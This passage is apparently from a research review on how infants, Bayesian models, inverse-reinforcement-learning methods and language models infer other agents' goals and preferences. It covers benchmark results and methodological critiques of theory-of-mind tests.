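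Infants themselves find the benchmark hard. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed it to 11-month-olds over Zoom, with 47 to 49 infants per task in the main experiment. The infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks, the object swap and the efficient agent. The swap result was borderline (p = 0.049), although a smaller first experiment had found the same effect.

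In one of the tasks the infants failed, the shape's favourite object was out of reach. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the rearranged barriers may have made the test scene look like a different place, where the infants did not assume the shape still had the same goal. If so, infants too can fail to carry a goal over to a new setting.

### Building the expectations in

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote these expectations into a model. It is hierarchical because it keeps beliefs at two levels, about what an agent wants on this trial and about what sort of agent it is. It works as follows:

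1. Each agent has a probability of choosing each object. Before the first trial, the model treats every possible set of these probabilities as equally likely.
2. Each agent also has a β, the reliability in the Boltzmann rule, with five possible values between 0.2 and 0.8.
3. On each trial, the agent picks a goal according to its preferences, after ruling out any objects it can't reach.
4. The agent then moves by the Boltzmann rule. Each step costs 1 and each diagonal step √2, and a search algorithm finds the cheapest route to each object.
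5. The model uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the goal and β from the observed steps, and carries them over to the next trial.

With two objects, this amounts to counting. If an agent has clearly gone to the ball on all n trials so far, the probability that it will want the ball next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). That is two thirds after one trial and 90% after eight.

The model then measures how much the ending changes the probabilities it assigns to the agent's possible goals. If the agent goes to the bear after eight trips to the ball, the probability that it wants the bear rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, a shift of 0.9. Another trip to the ball gives a shift of only 0.1. A fitted curve converts the shift into a plausibility rating, and the dividing line between plausible and implausible is at about 0.5. The model does the same for changes in its estimate of β and for movements that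 no goal explains. It multiplies the three ratings, so an ending that is surprising in any one respect counts as implausible.

By the same arithmetic, a single familiarisation trial would be enough in a clear case, since the two endings would then give shifts of 0.67 and 0.33. This few-shot inference works because the model can't represent a preference for a place.

On the preference task, the model scored 99.7%. Gandhi and colleagues had tested three neural networks, which scored 26%, 48% and 48% after training on more than 20,000 background episodes. The two that scored 48% mostly predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object. The one that scored 26% had learned to predict that the shape would go to the old place, although agents in its training data followed objects.

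The comparison isn't quite fair, because the designers built much of the model by hand. It reads positions and identities from data files rather than video, and it has the rules of the grid built in, including what a key does to a barrier. The designers also fitted two of its surprise curves to 220 artificial episodes that resembled the test, and set the third by hand. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) left the model out of their own comparison in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* because of its strong assumptions and tailored scoring.

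They introduced a network called IRENE and compared it with the earlier networks and a video transformer by Hein and Diepold. The numbers are the percentage of pairs in which the unexpected ending was more surprising than the expected one.

| What the task requires | Networks of 2021 | Video transformer | IRENE | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting the same object after a swap | 26–48 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
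| Tying a preference to one agent | 48–50 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Accepting a second choice if the first is out of reach | 74–82 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Expecting an efficient agent to stay efficient | 93–100 | 98–100 | 98–100 | 95–97 |
| Not expecting efficiency from an inefficient agent | 50–74 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Expecting a trip to the key only when it is needed | 67–80 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

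Each of the newer networks fixes some failures and keeps others. IRENE is the more informative comparison because, like the hierarchical model, it gets its scenes from the data files. Its 48.5% on the preference task suggests that the hierarchical model's advantage there doesn't come only from not having to interpret visual input. But these small networks were trained only on the benchmark's episodes, so their scores are a poor guide to what large models trained on general video and text can do.

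### Learning the expectations from related tasks

Hand-building gets harder as settings become more realistic, and a learner can instead get its prior from other tasks. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an algorithm called MandRIL. The reward function is a neural network that takes in images, and its parameters start at θ. For each training task, the algorithm takes a few demonstrations and adjusts the parameters a little to fit them:

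φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

L measures how improbable the demonstrations are under the maximum-entropy path formula, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. In effect, the step raises the reward of places the expert visits more often than the current reward predicts. The algorithm then checks how well φ explains other demonstrations of the same task and changes θ to improve that result, averaged over many tasks. So θ only has to be a good starting point, even if it is not a good reward function for any task.

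When a new task arrives, the learner starts at θ and takes up to about 20 steps. It can reach reward functions near θ much more easily than distant ones, so θ works much like the centre of a prior. The match with a bell-shaped prior is exact for simple linear models under certain conditions, but only a loose analogy for deep networks.

One set of tests used an overhead map with three objects drawn from a collection of 100. One object was the goal, the other two were obstacles, and the expert preferred dirt to grass. The learner saw demonstrations in one layout and had to plan in another. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while learning from scratch needed 20 or more to match it. MandRIL also beat the alternatives when the objects had not appeared in training.

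A harder set used simulated houses seen from the agent's first-person view. The table gives success rates in houses that were not in the training data, after five demonstrations of the new task.

| Method | Going to an object or place | Moving an object somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Starting from random parameters | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| Starting from a reward fitted to all the training tasks | 89.7% | 38.3% |
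| MandRIL before any demonstrations | 34.6% | 4.3% |
| Copying the behaviour | 12.0% | 3.7% |

The learned prior barely matters for the easy tasks but helps noticeably with the hard ones. The learner that started from scratch was a strong competitor partly because it had access to every view of the new house, more than 2,000 images on average. A reward fitted to all the training tasks at once did worse than a random start, even though it used the same past data as MandRIL. Past experience therefore helps only if it leaves the learner easy to change.

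MandRIL has to work out how an agent would behave under each reward it tries, so it needs the training environments as well as the recordings. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that people may have recordings of a robot cleaning many rooms but no way to recreate the rooms. Their method, MPG, uses recordings of related tasks, a few demonstrations of the new task, and practice in the new task's environment. It splits the reward in two:

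R(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The discriminator d is a network that takes a demonstration and one situation-action pair, and estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task would produce that pair. It trains on all the tasks together. Pairs from the same task as the demonstration are positive examples, while pairs from other tasks and from the robot's own attempts are negative. A robot that has seen many tasks can therefore recognise expert behaviour in a layout that no demonstration of the new task covered.

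The proximity function p estimates how many steps a situation is from the ones in the demonstrations. Liu and Zhang fix it at zero for demonstrated situations and make it as large as possible elsewhere, provided it exceeds the value of the next situation by no more than one step's worth. The shortest known way back to a demonstrated situation therefore sets its value. The weight λ was 100 in their experiments. Over an episode, the intermediate values of p cancel, as they do in potential shaping, leaving only how much closer the robot finished to the demonstrated situations than it started. Measuring this progress matters after a mistake, such as dropping a block, when d may give little sign of which way to go.

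Across nine simulated tasks, including a maze, block stacking and robot-arm moves such as opening a door, MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points above the best competing method for each task. Without the recordings of other tasks, its performance in most environments fell to about the level of the proximity term alone, so the recordings were contributing to MPG's success.

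Seven of the nine tasks used ten or fewer demonstrations, but block stacking and one of the arm tasks used 25. MPG also had 200 recordings of each related task, and these tasks closely resembled the target task. In block stacking, the target was to put the purple block on the blue one, and the related recordings showed purple on green and black on blue. The related recordings must come from the same robot in the same kind of setting. Because the reward changes along with the policy during training, it can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch. MPG can complete a task whose layout varies, but it doesn't produce a description of the goal that could be used in other settings.

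### The language in which goals are written

A goal description that can be used in new settings has to be written in some language, and any language makes some goals easier to write than others. Davidson, Todd and colleagues, in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, write goals as small programs that compute a score from what happens. They asked people to invent goals for a computer game in which the player launches a ball at bins, boxes, portals and conveyor belts. One participant's goal was to land the ball in a basket for 10 points, with 2 more for breaking a box. Its program checks whether the ball is in the basket at the end and whether a box broke at any time, then adds up the points. The programs can also use an operator for sequences, such as passing over the conveyors without touching a portal and then landing in the bin.

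"Land the ball in the bin" takes only a few symbols in this language, while "stop the ball 3.7 units from the left wall on odd-numbered shots" would take many more, if it could be written at all. An observer that halves a goal's prior probability for every extra symbol would therefore favour the kinds of goals people invent. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because a preference for short programs favours those goals only if somebody has chosen the right vocabulary for the language. Davidson and colleagues adapted their language to the game so that it could express the goals their participants invented.

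The researchers collected 394 goals and used 354 of them to test inference. The observer sees at least six shots by the person who invented a goal, and has to pick that goal from a set of two to eight that people invented for the same level. For each candidate, the method scores all 36,000 combinations of power and angle in simulation. It then blurs the scores, so that near misses get some credit, and turns them into probabilities with a version of the Boltzmann rule. It picks the candidate that makes the person's shots most probable.

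The method beat chance for every number of candidates and on every level, but it was far from perfect. One reason is that six shots provide little evidence. In the reported fit, a person's shot was on average only about twice as probable under their own goal as under random firing. People may also have missed some shots deliberately, to show what earns fewer points.

Davidson and colleagues treated all the candidates as equally likely, so their experiment shows that programs can connect goals to behaviour, but not how much a prior over programs would help. They suggest learning such a prior from the goals they collected and using it to build a goal from scratch, which is closer to what a person does when watching a stranger play.

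Netanyahu and colleagues use a simpler language for arranging objects. A goal is a graph, with the objects as points and a line between any two whose relationship matters. A line can also be labeled to show that only the distance or only the direction between the two objects matters. This language builds in the assumption that goals concern pairs of objects, and the method, called GEM, adds a preference for graphs with few lines.

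GEM starts from one demonstration and fits a reward that treats every pair of objects as important. It then proposes a change, such as no longer treating the circle and the square as an important pair. To test the change, it creates an arrangement that the new reward rates highly and the old one doesn't, and asks whether it is acceptable. If the answer is yes, GEM keeps the change. Otherwise, it returns to the old reward.

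In eight simulated tasks, the reward learned from the demonstration alone did not lead to the goal in a new layout, but GEM greatly improved the reward by asking a simulated judge questions. In a ninth task, three people each answered 30 yes-or-no questions, and GEM correctly inferred that only the distance between two circles mattered. Calling this "one-shot" is generous, because most of the evidence about what could vary came from the answers. Still, GEM used no recordings of other tasks, and the language kept the number of sensible questions small enough for a person to answer.

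### When the goal is an unexpected one

Every prior that speeds up inference for some goals slows it down for others. In the example with 1,000 goals, an observer that gave the 980 unlikely ones a probability of zero could never infer any of them. If it instead spread 5% of its probability evenly across them, an expected goal would still reach 95% after three demonstrations, so the change would barely slow inference for expected goals. If the person had an unexpected goal, the observer would be confidently wrong during the first few demonstrations, giving the true goal a probability of only 2% after three, but 89% after six.

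In the benchmark, the video transformer scored 34.1% with inefficient agents, below chance. It more often treated a detour as surprising when the agent had always taken detours than when the agent had previously been efficient. In the house experiments, the reward fitted to all the training tasks cut success at moving objects from 48.1% to 38.3%. MandRIL handled unfamiliar objects, but the new tasks still had one goal and two obstacles, so the test didn't include a new kind of goal.

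The reserve also helps only if the observer can represent the unexpected goal. The benchmark treats objects as the right answer, but Gandhi and colleagues ask whether people might think more about places when they watch something move around a map instead of reaching. Suppose an agent wants the spot on the left, where the ball happens to be. After eight visits, the hierarchical model gives a 90% probability that the agent wants the ball. The ball and the bear then swap, and the agent goes left to the bear. The model had given this move a low probability, but it can only count the move as one visit to the bear against eight to the ball. The agent would have to make seven more visits to the bear before the model rated the two objects equally. If the objects then swapped again, the model would rate left and right as equally likely.

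## Language models reading goals from observed actions

The hierarchical model could not represent a wish for a place. A language model has fewer such gaps because it can express almost any goal in words, including odd ones. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one simulated person likes fruit to go on the bed. Over three episodes she carries oranges, an apple, a banana and a strawberry to the bed, but puts a DVD and a pen on tables and a textbook in the bookshelf. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. Working from written logs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 put the grape and the banana on the bed and left the pencil alone. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, put all three on the bed.

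GPT-4.1 can't have got that plan from common sense about where fruit belongs. But people mostly want ordinary things, so a model that always guesses the usual goal will often be right without weighing any evidence.

### Two ways to tell evidence from guesswork

Researchers can withhold the demonstrations, so that any correct answer has to come from the model's prior, the instruction or the scene. They can also add demonstrations and see whether the answers improve.

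As in the corridor example, an observer who weighs evidence will give up even a strong prior after seeing enough evidence against it. But a model that just guesses the usual goal will give the same wrong answer no matter how many trips to the bed it reads about.

Demonstrations can't improve a model's score much when common sense already gives the right answer. If the score does rise, the content of the demonstrations may not be the reason. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models records of earlier attempts at various tasks and the reward for each attempt. The records helped, but shuffled or corrupted records helped just as much. Those tasks didn't involve inferring anyone's goal, but the same could happen in tests that do. A stricter control would swap in another person's demonstrations and check whether the model's answer changes to fit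 that person.

### Household preferences, with and without demonstrations

Xu and colleagues' benchmark, Preference-based Planning, covers 290 preferences. Of these, 75 concern a single action, such as how full to pour a glass, 135 concern handling and storage, and 80 concern the order of tasks. The main experiments use only the storage and ordering preferences. The three unlabelled episodes in each test case may show several preferences at once, and the new instruction and scene determine which one matters. The scenes come from 50 simulated homes, offices and shops with over 3,000 objects, so a model can't identify a preference just by recognising a particular fridge.

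GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time with the demonstrations and 50% without them. The 85% is an average across storage and ordering rules, and the results for the two differed greatly, as described earlier. The other two recent models that read logs also show this difference.

| Model and input | Handling and storage: no demonstrations | Three | Order of tasks: no demonstrations | Three |
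|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, logs | 82% | 92% | 19% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, logs | 82% | 90% | 18% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, logs | 84% | 91% | 19% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, logs | 40% | 73% | 6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 32% | 63% | 14% | 52% |

The demonstrations raise GPT-5.5's score by 10 points on handling and storage and by 59 points on the order of tasks. A model can guess most of the storage rules from common sense, so the handling and storage half of the benchmark would test inference better if it included more people with unusual preferences, such as keeping fruit on the bed.

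Xu and colleagues also varied the number of episodes from one to five. Accuracy generally rose, though by less with each added episode, and a small video model called EILEV sometimes did worse with five. So the better models pass both tests on ordering rules. Llama 3 8B gained 61 points from the demonstrations, and GPT-5.5 gained 59. GPT-5.5 led by 11 points with demonstrations and 12 without, so the newer model seems to have been better mainly at guessing.

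The prompt also gave the models help that a real helper wouldn't get, by listing all the possible preferences and asking the model to choose one. A language model could come up with its own candidates, but here it didn't have to. The list also complicates the earlier finding that Gemini plans better after writing down the preference, because the prompt for planning directly doesn't include it. On ordering rules, Gemini's plans were off by 24.5 steps when it planned directly. The error fell to 15.7 when the researchers asked it to work out the preference but output only a plan, and to 12.1 when it wrote the preference down first. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling Gemini to look for a preference.

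The ordering rules may also allow a shortcut. Some of them, such as cooking food before eating it, have an order that hardly anyone would reverse. A model could choose such a rule from the tasks in the episodes alone, without using their order. Shuffling the steps within each episode would show how much a model relies on this shortcut.

### What a new room costs, and for whom

On ordering rules, accuracy fell 9 points for GPT-5.5 and 16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the room was new. GPT-5.5 read logs that named every object and action, while Gemini had to recognise them in video frames taken once a second, so the smaller drop doesn't by itself show that GPT-5.5 generalises better. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the input, but they don't report testing any model on both logs and video, although GPT-5.5 also accepts video.

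Llama 3 8B's results give some support to their view. Although it is a far weaker model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, it named 67% of the ordering rules when given logs, against Gemini's 52%. The type of input probably explains much of the gap in overall accuracy, but it is less clear whether it explains the drop in accuracy in a new room. DeepSeek-v4-pro dropped 10 points with logs, and LLaVA-NeXT, an older open model, dropped 8 with video, though LLaVA-NeXT started at 33% and so had less room to fall. Xu and colleagues also found that the video models succeeded on largely different cases in the old room and the new one, which suggests that they had learned something about the room along with the rule.

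The people in the episodes are simulated. A program picks a preference, a scene and some objects, and a rule-based planner generates the actions. A simulated person never forgets to rinse the fruit, and never puts an orange in the fridge because the bed is covered in laundry. Her β in the Boltzmann rule is very high, so three episodes of her behaviour are stronger evidence of her preference than three mornings with a real person would be. The researchers also picked out the relevant episodes for the model, whereas a household robot would have to find them among months of recordings.

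### Recognising a goal before the plan is finished

In goal recognition, the observer sees some or all of a sequence of actions and chooses, from a list of candidates, the goal that best explains them. Researchers can easily vary the amount of evidence by changing how many actions they show. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested models on four planning puzzles, including stacking blocks and delivering packages, in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contained no solved examples. Each prompt gave the rules of the puzzle, the starting situation, about 14 candidate goals on average, and between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan, in order but with gaps. The model had to score every goal and return the one with the highest score, or all of them if several tied.

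The researchers compared the models with a symbolic method based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal has to take. If two of the four landmarks for making tea have appeared, and one of the five for making coffee, tea scores 0.5 and coffee scores 0.2, so the method selects tea. GPT-OSS-20B, in the table below, is a small OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Recogniser | Right goal in the answer, 10% of actions | 30% | 100% | Goals named at 10% | Goals named at 100% |
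|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 45% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 79% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 97% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Landmark method | 45% | 59% | 99% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

GPT-4o scored almost the same after seeing a tenth of the plan as it did after seeing all of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior knowledge and failed to integrate the evidence. The scores don't support so strong a conclusion, because an answer counts as correct if it includes the true goal, and a model can raise its score by naming more goals. In the easiest puzzle, which had only two candidate goals, GPT-4o scored 100% after seeing 10% of the actions, but it had named both candidates in 14 of the 15 problems.

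Naming 4.1 goals at random from a list of 14.5 would include the right one about 28% of the time, and naming 1.8 from 14.1 would include it about 13% of the time. By this rough comparison, GPT-4o went from 1.6 times chance to 3.5 times chance when it saw more actions. It named fewer goals without being wrong more often, so it did use some of the evidence. On the hardest puzzle, in which robots move containers around a dock, it did no better than chance. It found the right goal 25% of the time with the whole plan, and random guessing would have found it about 26% of the time.

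GPT-5.4 dropped from 47% to 37% for the same reason, as its answers went from naming 4.6 goals to 2.0 over that interval. A fairer measure gives a correct answer half credit if it names two goals, a third if it names three, and so on. On this measure, with a tenth of the actions observed, GPT-OSS-20B scores 28% and the landmark method 39%, so the small model's early lead disappears. With the whole plan observed, GPT-OSS-20B scores 94%, the landmark method 89%, GPT-5.4 66% and GPT-4o 32%.

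Surprisingly, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4 at every stage, most likely because it did more reasoning. It wrote between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The required format puts the scores before the explanation, so a model that hasn't reasoned beforehand gives its scores before working anything out. GPT-5.4's output was barely long enough for the scores and the explanation, so its results probably show how it performs with little reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues suggest repeating the test with the reasoning first. More tokens aren't enough by themselves, though. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote more than 13,000 tokens per problem but often returned nothing, and it found the right goal only 25% of the time when given the whole plan.

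The prompt also didn't tell the models that some actions were missing. Qwen sometimes declared the sequence impossible and stopped, and GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same score for that reason. The whole plan has no gaps, but it requires much less inference because a model can follow the actions to the end and check which goal has been achieved. GPT-4o's 45% at that stage seems to reflect errors in tracking the actions more than a failure to understand what people want. It also tended to favour whichever goal was listed first, a bias unrelated to the evidence.

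### Without a list of goals

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave the models no candidate goals to choose from. In their problems, a simulated person has several goals but has told a robot only some of them. The model reads the plan she expects the robot to follow, which rests on false beliefs about the starting situation, and has to name all her goals. Across five planning domains, Qwen3.5-27B found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, and Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, found between 30% and 49%. Qwen got the full list exactly right in 12% to 52% of cases, and Gemma in 4% to 31%. Slightly rewording the prompt cut Qwen's lowest full-list score from 12% to 1%.

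Requiring the exact list of goals is a harsh standard, because a finished plan often fits several lists. A robot that puts one block on top of another also ends up with an empty hand, and the plan doesn't show whether the person cared about that. Some of the mistakes therefore occur because the goals can't be identified from the plan alone, and even a perfect observer might make them. An observer could ask the person, but none of the models did so until the researchers prompted them to.

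These were fairly small open models. Their results show that removing the list makes the task hard for models of that size, but don't reliably predict how the largest models would perform.

### Disguised names

Puzzles about stacking blocks are common in training text, and names like "truck" and "package" suggest what people usually do with the objects. To remove these clues, researchers replace every name with a random string. The structure of the puzzle stays the same, so a symbolic planner does just as well. Gusmão and colleagues, citing studies of planning, write that the performance of language models then collapses. That was true of earlier models but not of the best recent ones.

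*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated planning tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with disguised names. Disguising the names reduced GPT-5's total from 205 to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 245 to 231. The strongest symbolic planner tested solved 234. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without a separate planner, succeeded about 97% of the time on easier puzzles, two sets of which have disguised names.

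Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Recognition does not appear to be the main reason for its success, because in the unrecognised domains it failed 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved without the disguise, compared with 7 of 104 in the recognised ones.

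Inverse planning requires the ability to plan, which Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently has even when the names are meaningless. It also requires working back from actions to a goal, which these tests don't measure. Gusmão et al. and Sikes and Sreedharan both leave goal recognition with disguised names to future work, so it remains unclear how much their models' scores depend on familiar words.

### Revising a guess, one choice at a time

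In simpler settings, researchers can compare a model's inferences with the exact answer from Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to the same user in each of five rounds, and learns after each round which one the user wanted. The user weighs departure time, duration, stops and price. Each weight takes one of five values between −1 and 1, which allows for up to 625 kinds of user. Some of them like long, expensive flights, so guessing what most travellers want helps little.

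Without extra training, Gemma 2 9B agreed with a Bayesian assistant's recommendations about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. Agreement rose to 69% after training on what users had actually wanted, and to 84% after training on the assistant's recommendations, even though the assistant is sometimes wrong about the user. This may be because nobody can know what the user wants early in the conversation, so training on the true answer rewards lucky guesses, while the assistant's recommendations depend only on the evidence so far.

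The two trained models also made different mistakes. When the model trained on the assistant's recommendations was wrong, it gave 52% of its probability to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The model trained on true answers gave 48% to the second choice and 26% to the last, so it was less sensitive to how close the options were. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested both models on the kind of task they had trained on, so we don't know whether either would be any better at interpreting what someone does in a kitchen. Even so, the untrained model's failure doesn't show that a model of this size can't learn to weigh evidence.

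Other work suggests that language models are better at making a first guess than at revising it. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model's guess about a user as the prior for a separate Bayesian learner. On three of seven datasets, covering choices such as which car or beer to buy, a single observed choice erased this prior's accuracy advantage over an uninformed one. On three others, an advantage of 2 to 4 points lasted to the end. Giving the choices directly to the language model and letting it do the updating scored up to 17 points lower than the Bayesian learner on some datasets and was never significantly better.

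An earlier study, *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024), found that giving a GPT model a longer history of choices helped with only a few types of user. Newer or larger models may do better. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that models often infer hidden structure as evidence accumulates over a conversation, and that this generally improves with scale. Explicitly conditioning on the structure they had inferred also helped, much as stating a preference helped Gemini plan.

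### Taking a motive into another game

A person's preference stays the same in a new room. In a different kind of situation, though, the same motive may lead to the opposite action, and an observer who has learned only the person's habit will predict wrongly. Psychologists test this with the Social Prediction Game. According to Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction*, each round shows a two-by-two grid of payoffs for two players. Two of the four outcomes have the same payoffs in every round, while the payoffs of the other two vary.

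In this invented version, a player gets 10 if both players cooperate and 5 if neither does.

| Payoff for cooperating alone | Payoff for defecting alone | Player who wants the highest possible payoff | Player who wants to avoid the worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 7 | 12 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 | 12 | Defects | Defects |
| 7 | 8 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

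One choice in the first game is enough to tell a greedy player from a cautious one. A player who cooperates in the first game is greedy and will defect in the second. An observer who had concluded "she cooperates" would wrongly predict that she will cooperate again. The third and fourth games can't distinguish the two types of player, because both would make the same choice.

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had several recent language models predict what players would do. The best models came close to human accuracy, but the models' predictions didn't improve over the rounds, which suggests that they relied on a general idea of how people play. The study also used the Inspection Game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. Unlike people, the models didn't recognise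 a player's motive or apply what they knew about the player in this new game. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the best models understood the players about as well as people do.

Some newer models adapt to their opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play 150 rounds of the Inspection Game against a program that anticipates its opponent's reactions. GPT-5 earned 0.53 points per round, about the same as people, who earned 0.55. GPT-4.1 earned 0.37 and changed its choice in only 4% of rounds. But when the researchers told it to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, it earned 0.56, so its low score was partly due to not using an ability it had.

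In Sohail and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored higher than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors with letters in place of the usual names. It also did better against opponents that reasoned more deeply, while people did worse. This is stronger evidence than a good score on a story about what a character believes, because the model has to act on what it has worked out. It doesn't contradict Shrestha and colleagues, though, because the opponents were programs that followed a set strategy, GPT-5 played each for at least 40 rounds, and it never had to use what it had learned about an opponent in a different game.

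Models have done well at finding the aim of an unfamiliar game by playing it themselves. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models twelve small video games in which colours replaced the names of objects, along with general hints about how such games work. The models took about as many steps as people to reach a first win. They solved between 11% and 65% of the levels, while people solved 75% under somewhat different rules. After a first win, some of the smaller models replayed the winning route even when their written reasoning had described a shorter one. A player can test a guess about the goal, for example by walking into the green square to see whether that wins, whereas an observer has to wait for the other person to do something informative.

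## Whether language models' social reasoning survives unfamiliar scenarios

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers mostly use short stories to test whether language models have it, because a story can give an observer the informative detail at once. In the best-known story, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because she didn't see Anne move it.

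The Sally-Anne story and its variants are common in the text that models train on, so a model can answer by following the familiar script of how such stories usually go. It would then give the same answer even when a new detail makes that answer wrong. For example, if the basket and the box are glass, Sally can see the marble as soon as she walks in, but a model following the script would still say that she will look in the basket.

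A helper needs to know what people want, but few of these tests cover that. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most work on the subject uses false-belief tests, stories like Sally's in which a character believes something untrue. Good scores on beliefs don't guarantee good scores on goals. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints results from MMToM-QA, which has questions about the beliefs and goals of a person in a home. In the version used, letters replaced the names of objects and places. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 96% of the belief questions correctly but only 51% of the goal questions, and DeepSeek R1 managed 74% and 25%. Both models are now old. Goals aren't always harder than beliefs. On ToMATO, which also covers desires and intentions, strong models fell short of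 people particularly on false beliefs, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Popcorn in a bag marked "chocolate"

The dispute over scripts began with Michal Kosinski of Stanford, who gave several models 40 false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). The May 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, which Kosinski compared with the performance of children aged three and a half. The January 2022 version solved 70%, which he compared with that of six-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct answer, that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate.

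In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman then changed details that should change the answer. He used this story and another in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| What Ullman changed | What the character should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer |
|---|---|---|
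| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | The cat's new place | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | The cat's new place | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The cat's new place | 97% |
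| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat's new place | 99% |

Ullman also had GPT-3.5 complete a passage about what Sam likes: "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating". With the transparent bag, the model gave popcorn a probability of 58% and chocolate 36%. Popcorn is the right answer, but it is inconsistent with the model's previous answer that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, because someone who is delighted to find what she thinks is chocolate presumably loves chocolate. Adding an extra space in the middle of the story made chocolate the more likely completion.

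Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two tasks out of 40 and relied on anecdotes instead of statistics. But he also made his own test harder in the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each task has one false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of all four. A model must get all eight right to pass, so one that always gives the usual false-belief answer fails. No model from before November 2022 passed a single task. Two later ones passed 20%, and GPT-4 passed 75%, about the same as six-year-olds. The early models' success disappeared once the control stories were added, much as Ullman would have predicted, but GPT-4 must have been doing more than repeating the usual answer.

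### What later models do with altered stories

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories on the same principles, two for each of seven alterations. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all write out reasoning before they answer. Most of the alterations no longer caused much trouble. Claude got full marks on five and no marks on the other two, in which the containers were transparent or the object lay on a container instead of in it. The other models also failed these two, except that GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers.

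In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was in plain view. Its reasoning summary listed who was away and when, and included the line "This is a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues think that a model would have to picture the scene to notice that the flower was visible. But Claude answered correctly in both stories about a transparent container with a misleading label, so it can work out that people see through clear material. Reliance on a familiar script seems to explain the error at least as well. There were only two stories per alteration and no human scores, so it is hard to conclude more.

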